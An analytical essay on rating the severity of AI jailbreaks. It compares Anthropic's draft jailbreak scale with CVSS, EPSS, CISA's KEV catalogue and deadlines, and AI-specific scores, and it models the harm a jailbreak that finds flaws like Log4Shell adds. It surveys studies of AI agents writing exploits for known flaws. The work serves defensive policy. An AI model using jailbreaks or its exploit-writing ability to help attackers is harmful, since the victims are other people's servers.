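The assessor must set the baseline at what attackers could do without the jailbreak under assessment, even if that jailbreak is already public. If the baseline included it, every public jailbreak would have zero capability gain, because any attacker could already use it. That would contradict the example Mitchell reports, in which the critical jailbreak at the top of the scale is a publicly shared prompt.

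How to score a second jailbreak of the same model is less clear. Suppose a public technique already gets a model to find a certain kind of flaw, and a researcher reports another that unlocks exactly the same ability. The second adds little for attackers while the first still works, but if the developer is about to block the first, the second could soon be their only way to use that ability. The score depends on whether the assessor counts an unfixed jailbreak as an existing tool. Anthropic includes "comparable publicly deployed resources" in the baseline, which could cover other companies' models but does not clearly cover a jailbroken version of the same one.

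### The drop to zero

Capability gain can decline gradually, but the CJS score drops abruptly at the end. The public technique from the illustration scores 0 for breadth, 3 for ease of weaponization and 4 for discoverability. As its capability gain falls from 4 to 3, 2 and 1, the sum falls from 11 to 10, 9 and 8. When capability gain reaches 0, the score drops from 8 to 0.

The drop is even larger for a broad jailbreak. A technique with maximum scores for breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability would have 13 points with a capability gain of 1, more than the expert-level Log4Shell find got in early December. With a gain of 0, it would be rated informational.

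An assessor who adds the scores needs a rule like this. Without it, a public prompt that reliably produced the contents of a hacking tutorial would get full marks for ease of weaponization and discoverability. It would score at least 8 points, one more than the confidential technique that found Log4Shell before anyone had patched it.

There is also a mathematical reason, although Anthropic does not derive the rule this way. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. On a logarithmic scale, adding points corresponds to multiplying the quantities they represent:

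log(gain × breadth × ease × discoverability) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(discoverability)

If the gain is zero, the product on the left is zero, however large the other factors are. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which an axis with a minimum of 0 points can't represent, so the zero rule covers this case. On the other axes, 0 points can only mean "small", because a jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability, or that one researcher keeps confidential, can still do harm.

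On a true logarithmic scale, a tiny capability gain would have a large negative score, and the total would fall smoothly as the gain approached zero. The CJS scale has no negative scores, so a jailbreak that saves an attacker one afternoon may score a 1 for capability gain and keep all its other points.

In practice, this gives the most weight to a judgement that reasonable people will often disagree about. Two assessors in early 2022 might score a jailbreak that locates Log4Shell in commercial products. One thinks free scanners already do this well enough and gives it a 0. The other has seen those scanners miss a few products and gives it a 1. They differ by one point on one axis, but their totals differ by 8, which probably puts them at least one severity level apart.

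Assessors cannot use discretion to lower a severity level, so one who thinks that 8 points overstate the danger can only lower the level by changing one of the four scores. Deciding that the capability gain is zero has by far the largest effect, and a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own models would be tempted to do this.

### Can a later assessment lower the level?

Anthropic writes that the final level "cannot be lowered below the initial CJS score". On its own, that rule could mean a jailbreak rated critical in 2021 must stay critical forever, which would contradict the Log4Shell example.

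The more natural reading is that the rule applies within one assessment. The assessor adds up the scores on the four axes to get an initial score, then considers reasons to raise it before setting the final level. The rule stops the assessor from subtracting anything between those two steps. A later assessment would score all four axes again and have its own minimum, so its final level could be lower.

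A jailbreak's first severity result does not seem to be permanent. Anthropic says that the assessor measures capability gain against the tools available "at the time of assessment", which would make little sense if that result were permanent. In the Log4Shell cases, the same behaviour also has different severity levels at different dates, and the change in the baseline of available tools is the only explanation for the fall.

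The draft still does not quite settle whether an old score can be revised. The three cases are separate hypothetical jailbreaks, and the last one involves a present-day model, so they do not show anyone lowering the score of an old report. The rules contain no procedure for rescoring and no date after which a score lapses. A cautious developer could therefore leave an old critical rating in place indefinitely, while another could rescore the same jailbreak a month later, and both could say they were following the draft. One sentence allowing reassessment, and a date next to every score, would remove the ambiguity.

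### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, so measuring what a jailbreak adds remains the central idea.

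Ferreira's three qualities do not include discoverability, although the Forum may treat it as part of how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. If the scale left discoverability out, leaking a technique would no longer raise its score, but publishing its results would still lower it. The confidential and public Log4Shell techniques from early December 2021 would get the same score, even though far more people could have used the public one.

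Any scale that includes capability gain needs a baseline, and its scores will change as the baseline does unless the scale fixes a date for the comparison. The Frontier Model Forum had run into this problem before it turned to jailbreaks. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the choice of baseline for assessing the risk that a model adds beyond existing tools as an open question that might benefit from harmonised practices across the industry. Without such practices, a developer that leaves rival AI models out of the baseline may find a large capability gain where one that includes them finds none. Under Anthropic's zero rule, the second developer would stop scoring at once.

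## Do other severity scores rise or fall when a technique becomes public?

Most scores for software flaws rise or stay the same when an exploit becomes public. Log4Shell still has a CVSS score of 10.0, and a new US directive gives federal agencies three days to fix flaws like it, yet a jailbreak that finds it rates CJS-0. These ratings don't conflict, because CVSS and the directive deal with the danger of an unpatched flaw, while the CJS scale rates the jailbreak as a tool for finding it. Once working attack code is online, the jailbreak is less useful even though the flaw is more dangerous.

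### The CVSS base score

CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams. Its base score depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account or a victim's help, and how much damage it does, none of which changes with the date. Apache changed the base score of the second Log4j flaw only because it had misjudged what the flaw allowed attackers to do.

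Log4Shell gets the most severe rating on every base metric in CVSS v3.1. Under the formulas in the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*, its score for ease of attack is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 3.9, and its impact score is about 6.0. The formula adds these and multiplies the sum by 1.08 because the flaw lets an attacker reach beyond the vulnerable component. The result is 10.7, which the formula caps at 10.0.

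The base score also doesn't depend on whether an attacker has other ways in. Suppose a server has ten flaws that each give a stranger full control. Each can score 10.0, although fixing only one would barely hinder an attacker. If CVSS measured what each flaw added to the other nine, each would score close to zero and the owner would have no reason to start patching.

### How a public exploit changes the CVSS score

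Version 3.1 has an optional second step, the temporal score, which adjusts the base score for circumstances that change:

temporal score = base score × exploit code maturity × remediation level × report confidence, rounded up to one decimal place

The three factors have these values:

| Factor | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Exploit code maturity | Unproven 0.91; proof of concept 0.94; functional 0.97; high 1.00 |
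| Remediation level | Official fix 0.95; temporary fix 0.96; workaround 0.97; no fix 1.00 |
| Report confidence | Unknown 0.92; reasonable 0.96; confirmed 1.00 |

For Log4Shell, the formula gives a score that rises and then falls slightly:

| Situation | Calculation | Temporal score |
|---|---|---|
| No known exploit, no fix, report not fully confirmed | 10.0 × 0.91 × 1.00 × 0.96 = 8.736 | 8.8 (high) |
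| Working public exploit, no fix, report confirmed | 10.0 × 1.00 × 1.00 × 1.00 = 10.0 | 10.0 (critical) |
| Same exploit, official fix available | 10.0 × 1.00 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 9.5 | 9.5 (critical) |

The real events could also support slightly different scores. The Alibaba engineer's email contained a working demonstration, so Apache could have used 0.94 for exploit maturity in November 2021, which gives 9.1. On 9 December, a strict assessor might have counted Apache's release candidate as a temporary fix, which gives 9.6. Even with these values, the public exploit raises the score, whereas on the CJS scale the same event removes the capability gain of a jailbreak that finds the flaw.

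A jailbreak's severity can also fall further than a CVSS score, from critical to nothing. With every factor at its lowest value, the CVSS 3.1 temporal formula multiplies the base score by about 0.795, so a flaw that starts at 10.0 can't fall below 8.0. Log4Shell has a base score of 10.0, so it will stay in the top two severity bands under that version.

*Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* simplifies this step. FIRST renamed the temporal metrics "threat metrics" and retired remediation level and report confidence. Only exploit maturity remains, and its three levels are unreported, proof of concept and attacked. An official fix therefore no longer lowers the score, so the Log4Shell score would not make its final drop from 10.0 to 9.5. There is a good case for this change, since a fix protects only the machines where somebody has installed it.

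FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* version 4.0 assumes the worst case if an assessor leaves exploit maturity blank. The base score is the same whether nobody has attacked a flaw or criminals use it every day. News of an exploit can therefore raise the score only by reversing an earlier reduction, and if nobody made one, the score doesn't change.

Many people see only the CVSS base score, which doesn't change over time. In 2020 NVD published no temporal scores but offered a calculator for working them out. The CVSS SIG, which develops CVSS, strongly recommends in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* that organisations add threat information and details of their own systems to the base score.

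### EPSS and the chance of an attack

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will observe an attack using a given vulnerability within the next 30 days. It does not measure severity. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), describes EPSS as a machine-learning model with several thousand inputs. The training data come from a few security companies that monitor their customers' networks, and the model produces new scores every day.

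Published exploit code is one of the inputs to EPSS, so a public exploit will usually raise the score. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, which trains the model, announced version 5 for 15 June 2026, with scores for more than 318,000 vulnerabilities and better detection of exploit code online. On the company's own test, where random guessing would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.0, version 5 scored 0.633, up from 0.514 for the previous version.

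EPSS does not use records of actual attacks as an input. The maintainers tried adding them, but the records show only which vulnerabilities someone has seen attackers use, and nobody knows whether the rest have been attacked. The model learned to give all the rest low scores, so it identified attacks that were already known but was bad at predicting new ones. Because EPSS leaves this evidence out, a vulnerability under attack today can have a misleadingly low score. The maintainers advise users who have evidence of attacks to rely on it and ignore the score.

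EPSS scores can also fall. Mell and Spring follow CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in called SupportCandy. Its score stayed at 0.00 for the first few months after publication, peaked at 0.16 at almost nine months, and then hovered around 0.05. Mell and Spring call this rise, peak and decline very typical. The decline somewhat resembles the fall in a jailbreak's capability gain, but the cause is different. An EPSS score falls when the model predicts fewer attacks, whether or not attackers have another way to do the same thing.

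### Scores that look back

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, so publishing an exploit isn't enough to add a flaw. Besides known use, a flaw needs a CVE number, an available fix or workaround, and some relevance to government systems or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the catalogue had 1,228 entries, about 0.5% of all CVE vulnerabilities. Entries, including Log4Shell, normally stay on the list permanently.

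No such list is complete, so Mell and Spring propose a formula for the probability that somebody has already observed an attack on a given flaw. They call it LEV, for "likely exploited vulnerabilities". It combines old EPSS scores, one for each 30-day period since the flaw received its first score:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that no attack was observed in one period. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that no attack was observed in any period, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one was. If the last period is shorter than 30 days, the formula scales down its EPSS score. A flaw with a steady EPSS score of 5% has a LEV of 46% after twelve periods, because 0.95 to the twelfth power is about 0.54. The SupportCandy flaw never had an EPSS score above 16%, but its LEV reached 70%.

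LEV can never go down, which suits a measure of what has already happened. Each new period either adds to it or leaves it unchanged. In another of the paper's examples, the EPSS score of a Microsoft database driver flaw had fallen back to 0.00, but its LEV was still 0.54.

Mell and Spring acknowledge that the accuracy of these probabilities is unknown because the data needed to test them are not public. They also note that the formula could magnify small errors if the 30-day periods are less independent than it assumes. EPSS counts attempts even against machines that are not vulnerable, so constant scanning can give an old, famous flaw a high LEV even if every relevant machine has a patch. Much of the Log4Shell traffic at the Indian telescope would count as exploitation, although no machine there was vulnerable.

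Mell and Spring suggest deciding what to patch by the highest of a flaw's EPSS score, its LEV, and 1.0 if it is on a KEV list. Log4Shell is on one, so it gets 1.0 and will keep that score for as long as it stays listed.

### Deadlines instead of scores

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives an action instead of a numerical score. An organisation reaches that action by answering questions about a flaw in a decision tree. The version CISA (2022) published has five questions: whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how much control it gives an attacker, whether attackers can automate the attack, how important the affected system is to the organisation's mission, and what harm the public could suffer. The four outcomes, from least to most urgent, are Track, Track*, Attend and Act.

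The exploitation question has three possible answers: none, a public proof of concept, or active attacks. Publishing an exploit can therefore make a flaw more urgent under this tree before anyone has used it.

In June 2026, CISA made a simpler tree compulsory for civilian federal agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive, bases the urgency of a fix on four variables, none of which is the CVSS score: whether strangers can reach the machine over a public network, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can automate every step of exploiting it, and whether they gain partial or total control. CISA says it made the change because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between the release of a patch and the first attacks.

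The directive revokes two earlier ones, as ExecutiveGov reports. One of them, BOD 22-01, had set up the KEV catalogue in 2021 and usually gave agencies about two weeks to fix anything on it. Agencies now have less time for the worst flaws and more for the rest. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations of answers. These eight cover the most and least serious kinds of flaw:

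| Kind of flaw | Can strangers reach the machine? | Deadline if not in KEV | Deadline if in KEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatable, total control (such as Log4Shell) | Yes | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Automatable, total control (such as Log4Shell) | No | 60 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Not automatable, partial control | Yes | 60 days | 14 days |
| Not automatable, partial control | No | Next major upgrade or rebuild | 14 days |

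The deadline changes most for a flaw like Log4Shell on a machine that can't be reached from the public internet. When CISA adds the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, the agency running the machine has three days to fix it instead of 60, although the code hasn't changed. The agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

A public exploit has much less effect here than in the 2022 tree. If a researcher posts working code and nobody uses it, the flaw stays out of the catalogue and the deadline stays the same, unless the code shows that attackers can automate the attack after all. CISA seems to have decided to wait for evidence of attacks, even though an agency may still have weeks left on its deadline when the first attack comes.

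Deadlines can also get longer. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a law firm's summary, notes that taking a system off the internet can change the required timeline. By CERT/CC's table, disconnecting a system with a flaw like Log4Shell would extend the deadline from three days to 60, but only while the flaw is not in CISA's catalogue.

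An old flaw can still get a short deadline. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes two old flaws that received new deadlines in August 2026. Agencies got three days to fix one from 2019 that lets attackers run code on Microsoft's SQL Server. They got two weeks to fix one from 2015 that attackers can use only if they already have access to the machine.

Agencies must meet the new timelines within 180 days of the directive's release, by 7 December 2026, but they may not have all the information they need. CISA says it publishes an assessment for every CVE number that covers everything except the machine's exposure. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, says only 45.8% of vulnerabilities had such an assessment in June. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells the missing assessments, but the figure is specific enough for CISA to correct if it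 is wrong.

### Two scores made for AI

0DIN's 0-to-10 Jailbreak Evaluation Framework is the closest of these scores to the CJS scale because it also rates jailbreaks. But it has no baseline and no term for time, so a Log4Shell jailbreak that worked equally well on the same range of models would get the same score in 2021 and today.

Publicity can still change a 0DIN score indirectly. A technique that works on every vendor's models gets 4 of its 10 points for breadth. If developers see the technique on a forum and block it on most of their models, it would lose most of those points when reassessed. On the CJS scale, the same forum post would raise the discoverability score before any developer reacted.

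The other score is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. It rates flaws in AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. Version 0.5, from 2025, averages the flaw's CVSS base score with a score for ten features that make an agent riskier, such as how independently it acts and which tools it can use. It then multiplies the average by a threat factor, which is highest when attackers are already using the flaw. A flaw with a base score of 6 in an agent that scores 8 would get 7 if attackers were already using it, and less if they weren't.

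AIVSS therefore has a term that changes with time, and as in CVSS, evidence of a working exploit raises the score. AIVSS has no baseline for what attackers could do without the flaw. An AIVSS assessor treats the AI agent as the possible victim and estimates how severe an attack on it could be. In the Log4Shell example, by contrast, the AI model is the attacker's tool, and the victims are other people's servers.

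### Which question each score answers

A company that still runs a vulnerable copy of Log4j should go by the CVSS score and the KEV entry. It should not delay the patch because of the zero on the CJS scale, which is for model developers deciding which jailbreak to fix first.

| Score or method | Question | Effect of publicity |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | How bad could this flaw be in the worst case? | None |
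| CVSS with temporal or threat metrics | How bad is it, given the exploits that exist now? | A public exploit raises it, but never above the base score |
| EPSS | How likely is an observed attack in the next 30 days? | A public exploit usually raises it; it often declines later |
| KEV catalogue | Have attackers used this flaw? | None until there is evidence of an attack |
| LEV | How likely is it that somebody has already observed an attack? | Rises faster when EPSS rises, and never falls |
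| BOD 26-04 | How soon must an agency fix this flaw on this machine? | Little until the flaw enters the KEV catalogue |
| Jailbreak Evaluation Framework | How widely and how well does this jailbreak work? | None directly; falls if developers block the technique |
| AIVSS | How dangerous is this flaw in this AI agent? | Evidence of an exploit raises it |
| CJS | What does this jailbreak give attackers that they could not get elsewhere? | Rises if the technique becomes public; falls to zero if everything it provides does |

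## Does publicity make a technique more dangerous or less?

Publicity can make a technique both more and less dangerous. More attackers exploit a flaw once it is public, so the total harm usually rises, but a jailbreak that finds the flaw after that adds less harm of its own.

### A simple model of added harm

For a software flaw, the marginal risk of a tool is the harm it adds:

added harm = exposed systems × (chance of attack with the tool − chance of attack without it)

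Exposed systems are machines that still have the flaw. The chance of attack is the chance that somebody breaks into a particular exposed system over a period such as a month. The total harm is the number of exposed systems multiplied by the chance of attack with the tool. In the table, the tool is a jailbroken AI model that finds the flaw, and all the numbers are invented.

| Situation | Exposed systems | Chance with the jailbreak | Chance without it | Total compromised | Added by the jailbreak |
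|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw secret, few attackers know the technique | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flaw secret, technique public | 1,000,000 | 15% | 0% | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Flaw public | 300,000 | 20.1% | 20% | 60,300 | 300 |

If the flaw becomes public while few attackers know the technique, the total rises from 10,000 to 60,300, and the jailbreak's share falls from 10,000 to 300. The total rises even though owners have patched 700,000 machines by then, because public exploits make the rest so easy to attack.

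If only the technique leaks, both numbers go up, because attackers still have no other way to learn about the flaw.

The jailbreak can add more harm after the flaw is disclosed than it did before. Suppose the jailbroken model can also find copies of the flaw that free scanners miss, and so raises the chance of attack from 20% to 25%. It would then add 15,000 compromised machines, up from 10,000 before disclosure.

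*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* splits risk into the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of its nine scenarios, estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI systems than without AI, and all four factors contributed to the increase. The simple formula combines the first three factors into one chance of attack and treats every machine as equally valuable. A jailbreak that adds only 300 victims could still matter a great deal if they were all hospitals.

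### Attacks before and after disclosure

The clearest evidence that attacks increase after disclosure comes from the antivirus company Symantec. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share them. They searched four years of download records for malicious files that Symantec had linked to particular vulnerabilities, looking for copies that had appeared before the vulnerability became public. They found such copies for 18 vulnerabilities, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks.

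Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. Afterwards, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times, though the typical increase was smaller. Symantec could recognise only files that it had linked to a flaw at some point, so the study probably missed some early attacks and may exaggerate the rise. But it would have to have missed an enormous number of them to reverse the result, and Log4Shell followed the same pattern.

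In the invented example, the chance of attack without the jailbreak is 0% while the flaw is secret, which assumes that nobody else finds it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), offers some evidence on that assumption. Ablon and Bogart analysed more than 200 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a research group they call BUSBY. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the group's stockpile. The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, although a quarter lasted less than about 18 months.

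A rediscovery rate of 0% would have been slightly too low in 2017. The study could not count rivals who found the same flaw and kept quiet, and they would raise the true rate. AI has probably raised it much further since. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, these companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese firms without access. The capability gain from a jailbreak that finds a secret flaw may therefore last months today, when it might once have lasted years.

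### Disclosure and automation

Not every attacker can exploit a flaw on the day it becomes public. Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, studied the three flaws that appeared most often in the incident reports CERT/CC received between 1996 and 1999. They read the report summaries and counted only clear break-ins.

One flaw was in phf, a directory program that came with popular web servers. A researcher posted the details in February 1996, and fixes followed within weeks. In June somebody released a script that automated the attack. Intrusions increased sharply only in August, six months after disclosure, and continued until November 1998. The other two flaws, in mail servers and in the software that translates internet names into addresses, followed a similar pattern. In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before victims reported intrusions.

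Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh conclude that automation, not disclosure alone, set off the widespread attacks. They concede that disclosure may be an indirect cause, because nobody can write a public script for a flaw that is still secret. Their sample is small and unrepresentative, since they studied only three flaws, chosen because they had the most incidents, and victims decided whether to report. However, Browne, Arbaugh and colleagues (2000) found in *A Trend Analysis of Exploitations* that one formula could describe the growth in reported incidents for all three.

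The chance of an attack without the jailbreak rises a little when a flaw's details become public and much more when anybody can download a script that exploits it. Between those two dates, a jailbroken model that writes the exploit can still add a lot of harm.

Turning a demonstration into a usable exploit takes a further step. A proof of concept often only crashes a program, whereas a functional exploit achieves everything the flaw allows. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Exploitability*, examined 103,137 vulnerabilities published between 1999 and March 2020. Published proofs of concept were usually available on the day of disclosure, but many of those vulnerabilities had no known functional exploit.

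Suciu and colleagues trained a model to estimate the chance that somebody would develop a functional exploit, and updated the estimate as write-ups and code appeared. One month after disclosure, 86% of the vulnerabilities it flagged did get one, compared with 49% for the best earlier method. When they used the CVSS v3 exploitability score in the same way, the figure never exceeded 19% at any threshold, partly because that score doesn't change as new information comes out. The model predicts whether an exploit will exist, not whether criminals will use it, but existence is what an assessor needs to know to set a baseline.

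### Scanners help both sides

Scanners reduce the number of exposed systems when defenders use them to find and patch machines, but they make an attack more likely on those still exposed when attackers use them to choose targets. Some of the 1990s mail-server incidents involved scans of several million addresses, and an attacker looking for phf could use a search engine instead.

The exposed population also shrinks unevenly. Suppose that 800,000 of the million machines in the invented example belong to organisations that scan regularly, and 200,000 are old appliances, home routers and forgotten servers. A month after disclosure, 120,000 of the regularly scanned machines and 180,000 of the neglected ones are still exposed. The total is 300,000, as in the table, but neglected machines now make up 60% of it, up from 20% at disclosure.

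Real attacks show a similar divide. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, most of the exploited flaws in Chinese products are in routers and cameras, which networks of infected devices attack in bulk. The first evidence of exploitation appears a median of 175 days after publication, compared with zero days for the American companies with access to Mythos Preview, whose products include operating systems and browsers. The study attributes much of this gap to slower detection, which results from fewer people watching the routers and cameras.

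The machines still exposed after a year are disproportionately those that scanners miss or that their owners never scan. A tool that finds the missed machines could add more harm per machine than it would have in the first week, although some will be so deep inside a network that attackers can't reach them either.

### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

Several organisations now report that the time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen to zero or below. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* puts the average at −7 days, meaning attacks typically begin a week before a patch is available. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the same average was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses data from the Zero Day Clock project, in which the median fell from 771 days for flaws disclosed in 2018 to zero for those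 disclosed in 2025 and 2026.

Other datasets give very different answers:

| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Mean time from patch to exploitation, 2025 | −7 days |
| *Certifying Ghosts* | Median time from disclosure to first trusted exploit, flaws disclosed in 2025–2026 | 0 days |
| *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* | Median time from publication to first evidence of attack, January 2024 to March 2026 | 0 to 175 days, depending on the group of firms |
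| Bonhomme and Dulaunoy | Median time from disclosure to first recorded exploitation, where exploitation came later | 298 days |

The 298-day figure is almost certainly too high. Most of the exploitation dates Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find were for when a catalogue listed the flaw, which may be long after the first attack. They left out days when a catalogue added a large backlog, but they could not tell individual late entries from prompt ones.

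The Zero Day Clock has the opposite problem. Attackers had eight years to use a flaw disclosed in 2018, but only a few months to use one disclosed in early 2026 before the data ended in July. The median leaves out any 2026 flaw that attackers first use in 2028, so recent years look faster than they will turn out to be. The fall in the median is too large for this to explain all of it.

The negative average is a poor measure of how quickly attackers turn public information into attacks, which the model depends on. Attackers who exploit a flaw before its disclosure did not learn about it from the disclosure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn that averages of this kind mix zero-days with flaws that attackers picked up later, and a few long zero-day campaigns can pull the average below zero.

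*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* counts 1,265 exploited flaws from thousands of vendors, small and large, excluding the companies with Mythos access, the Chinese firms and 26 other large firms. Attackers were already using 41% of these flaws when they were published. Evidence of attacks on another 25% appeared within 90 days, and on the remaining 34% after that. Attackers are often fast, but a substantial share of exploitation starts, or at least comes to light, months after disclosure.

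All these intervals also cover only exploited flaws, about 1.5% of the total in that group, so a median of zero doesn't mean that attackers use most new flaws immediately. But the number they use seems to be growing. The security firm Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

*Certifying Ghosts* says its data do not prove that AI caused the acceleration. AI probably explains little of the early acceleration, because the Google Cloud average had already fallen from 63 days to −1 by 2024, when AI models were only starting to exploit known flaws in experiments.

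### AI-written exploits for known flaws

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an early test in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of only 15 publicly known vulnerabilities, while GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanners exploited none. GPT-4 had a description of each vulnerability.

Results in 2025 were mixed. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues gave a Google Gemini model 50 new challenges covering different stages of a cyberattack (*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, 2025). It solved 12, but none of the hard ones. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested AI agents on 80 real flaws and found that they could reproduce flaws in simple libraries but consistently failed on services with several components and a login.

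By 2026 agents could reproduce many known flaws for a few dollars each:

- *FORGE* (2026) reports that a system called CVE-GENIE reproduced 51% of 841 vulnerabilities at $2.77 each. Another 110 attempts failed because the system could not set up the vulnerable software, an obstacle that matters less to an attacker who already has a live target.
- *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested agents on flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. Successful attempts took an average of 12 to 19 minutes, depending on the model setting, and cost about $2.50.
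- *NICE* (2026) used a deliberately cheap model and spent an average of $0.73 per vulnerability. The agent could consult public proofs of concept, so it did not have to work out every exploit for itself.

Reproducing a flaw in a laboratory is easier than attacking a well-defended company. But the price of reproducing flaws still matters for the baseline, because cheaper models can now do some of this work.

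The strongest published result comes from Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), which tested Mythos Preview on flaws for which vendors had already written patches. According to The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast*, the model produced exploits for 18 of 21 Microsoft flaws, the first in 31 minutes. Microsoft had described exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the flaws. Such a rating partly reflects how much work an exploit takes, so it becomes outdated when exploits take less work.

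Anthropic's researchers think earlier models could probably have written such exploits too, given enough time and a good set-up, but that models can now write them faster and in larger numbers. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* quotes their claim that one person without special expertise can now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic’s Mythos Can Serve Up N-Day Exploits in Minutes or Hours* (2026) points out that this person would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

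These other steps may be one reason why more exploits have not yet led to more attacks. After the selected companies got access to Mythos Preview, the number of their flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms, roughly in line with the rise in flaws they disclosed. The number that attackers exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. The evidence is still thin because the figures rule out a doubling of attacks but not a smaller change, and attackers did not have Mythos Preview.

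If attackers have limited capacity, the simple formula overstates the added harm. A criminal group that uses a new exploit may drop an old one, so some of its new victims replace victims it would have had anyway.

### What a shorter interval does to the model

When exploits arrive sooner, attackers find more machines unpatched. Suppose a patch comes out for a flaw in a million machines, and owners install it on 10,000 machines a day. Attackers launch one wave of attacks on the day they get a working exploit, and break into 20% of the machines that are still exposed. These numbers are again invented:

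| Exploit available without the jailbreak | Exploit available with the jailbreak | Total compromised with the jailbreak | Compromised without it | Added by the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | Day 1 | 198,000 | 100,000 | 98,000 |
| Day 2 | Day 1 | 198,000 | 196,000 | 2,000 |

The total is the same in both rows, but the jailbreak adds 98,000 victims if other attackers need seven weeks to write an exploit and only 2,000 if they need two days. (The formula needs a small adjustment because the number of exposed systems now differs between the two sides of the comparison.) Faster exploit writing makes a jailbreak more severe if only the jailbroken model is capable of it, and less severe once freely available models are almost as fast.

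Faster patching helps little when attackers are this quick. If owners patched 50,000 machines a day instead of 10,000, they would finish on day 20, long before an exploit that arrives on day 50. If the exploit arrived on day 1, the faster rate would only reduce the number of victims from 198,000 to 190,000.

An exploit can arrive before owners are able to patch. In Anthropic's tests, gentic.news reports, the first Firefox exploit was ready 18 days before the repaired version shipped. Log4j had a similar gap of several days in December 2021. During such a gap, every machine running the software is exposed, and a jailbroken model that can work out the flaw from the fix adds the most harm if few other tools can do the same.

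## How do assessors establish what attackers could already do?

Before assessors can measure what a jailbreak adds, they have to decide which other tools attackers have. This is easy for Log4Shell today because both scanners and existing AI models can find the flaw, as IT Brief New Zealand notes. Most findings are harder to judge. Some tools that might count are free to download, while others are commercial AI models with their own safeguards. The set of tools also changes quickly, and a leading model in July may be out of date by November.

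### What may count in the baseline

The least controversial part of the baseline is the software that security people used before AI, such as scanners, fuzzers and public collections of exploits. Anyone can get it, and assessors can test what it does by running it. But it mostly deals with flaws that somebody has already described, so if the baseline includes nothing else, almost any capable model looks like a large gain over it.

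Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are harder to measure but also clearly belong in the baseline of what attackers could already do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that developers cannot monitor private copies of such a model or withdraw it, and that users can remove its safeguards. Whatever the model can do therefore stays in the baseline permanently.

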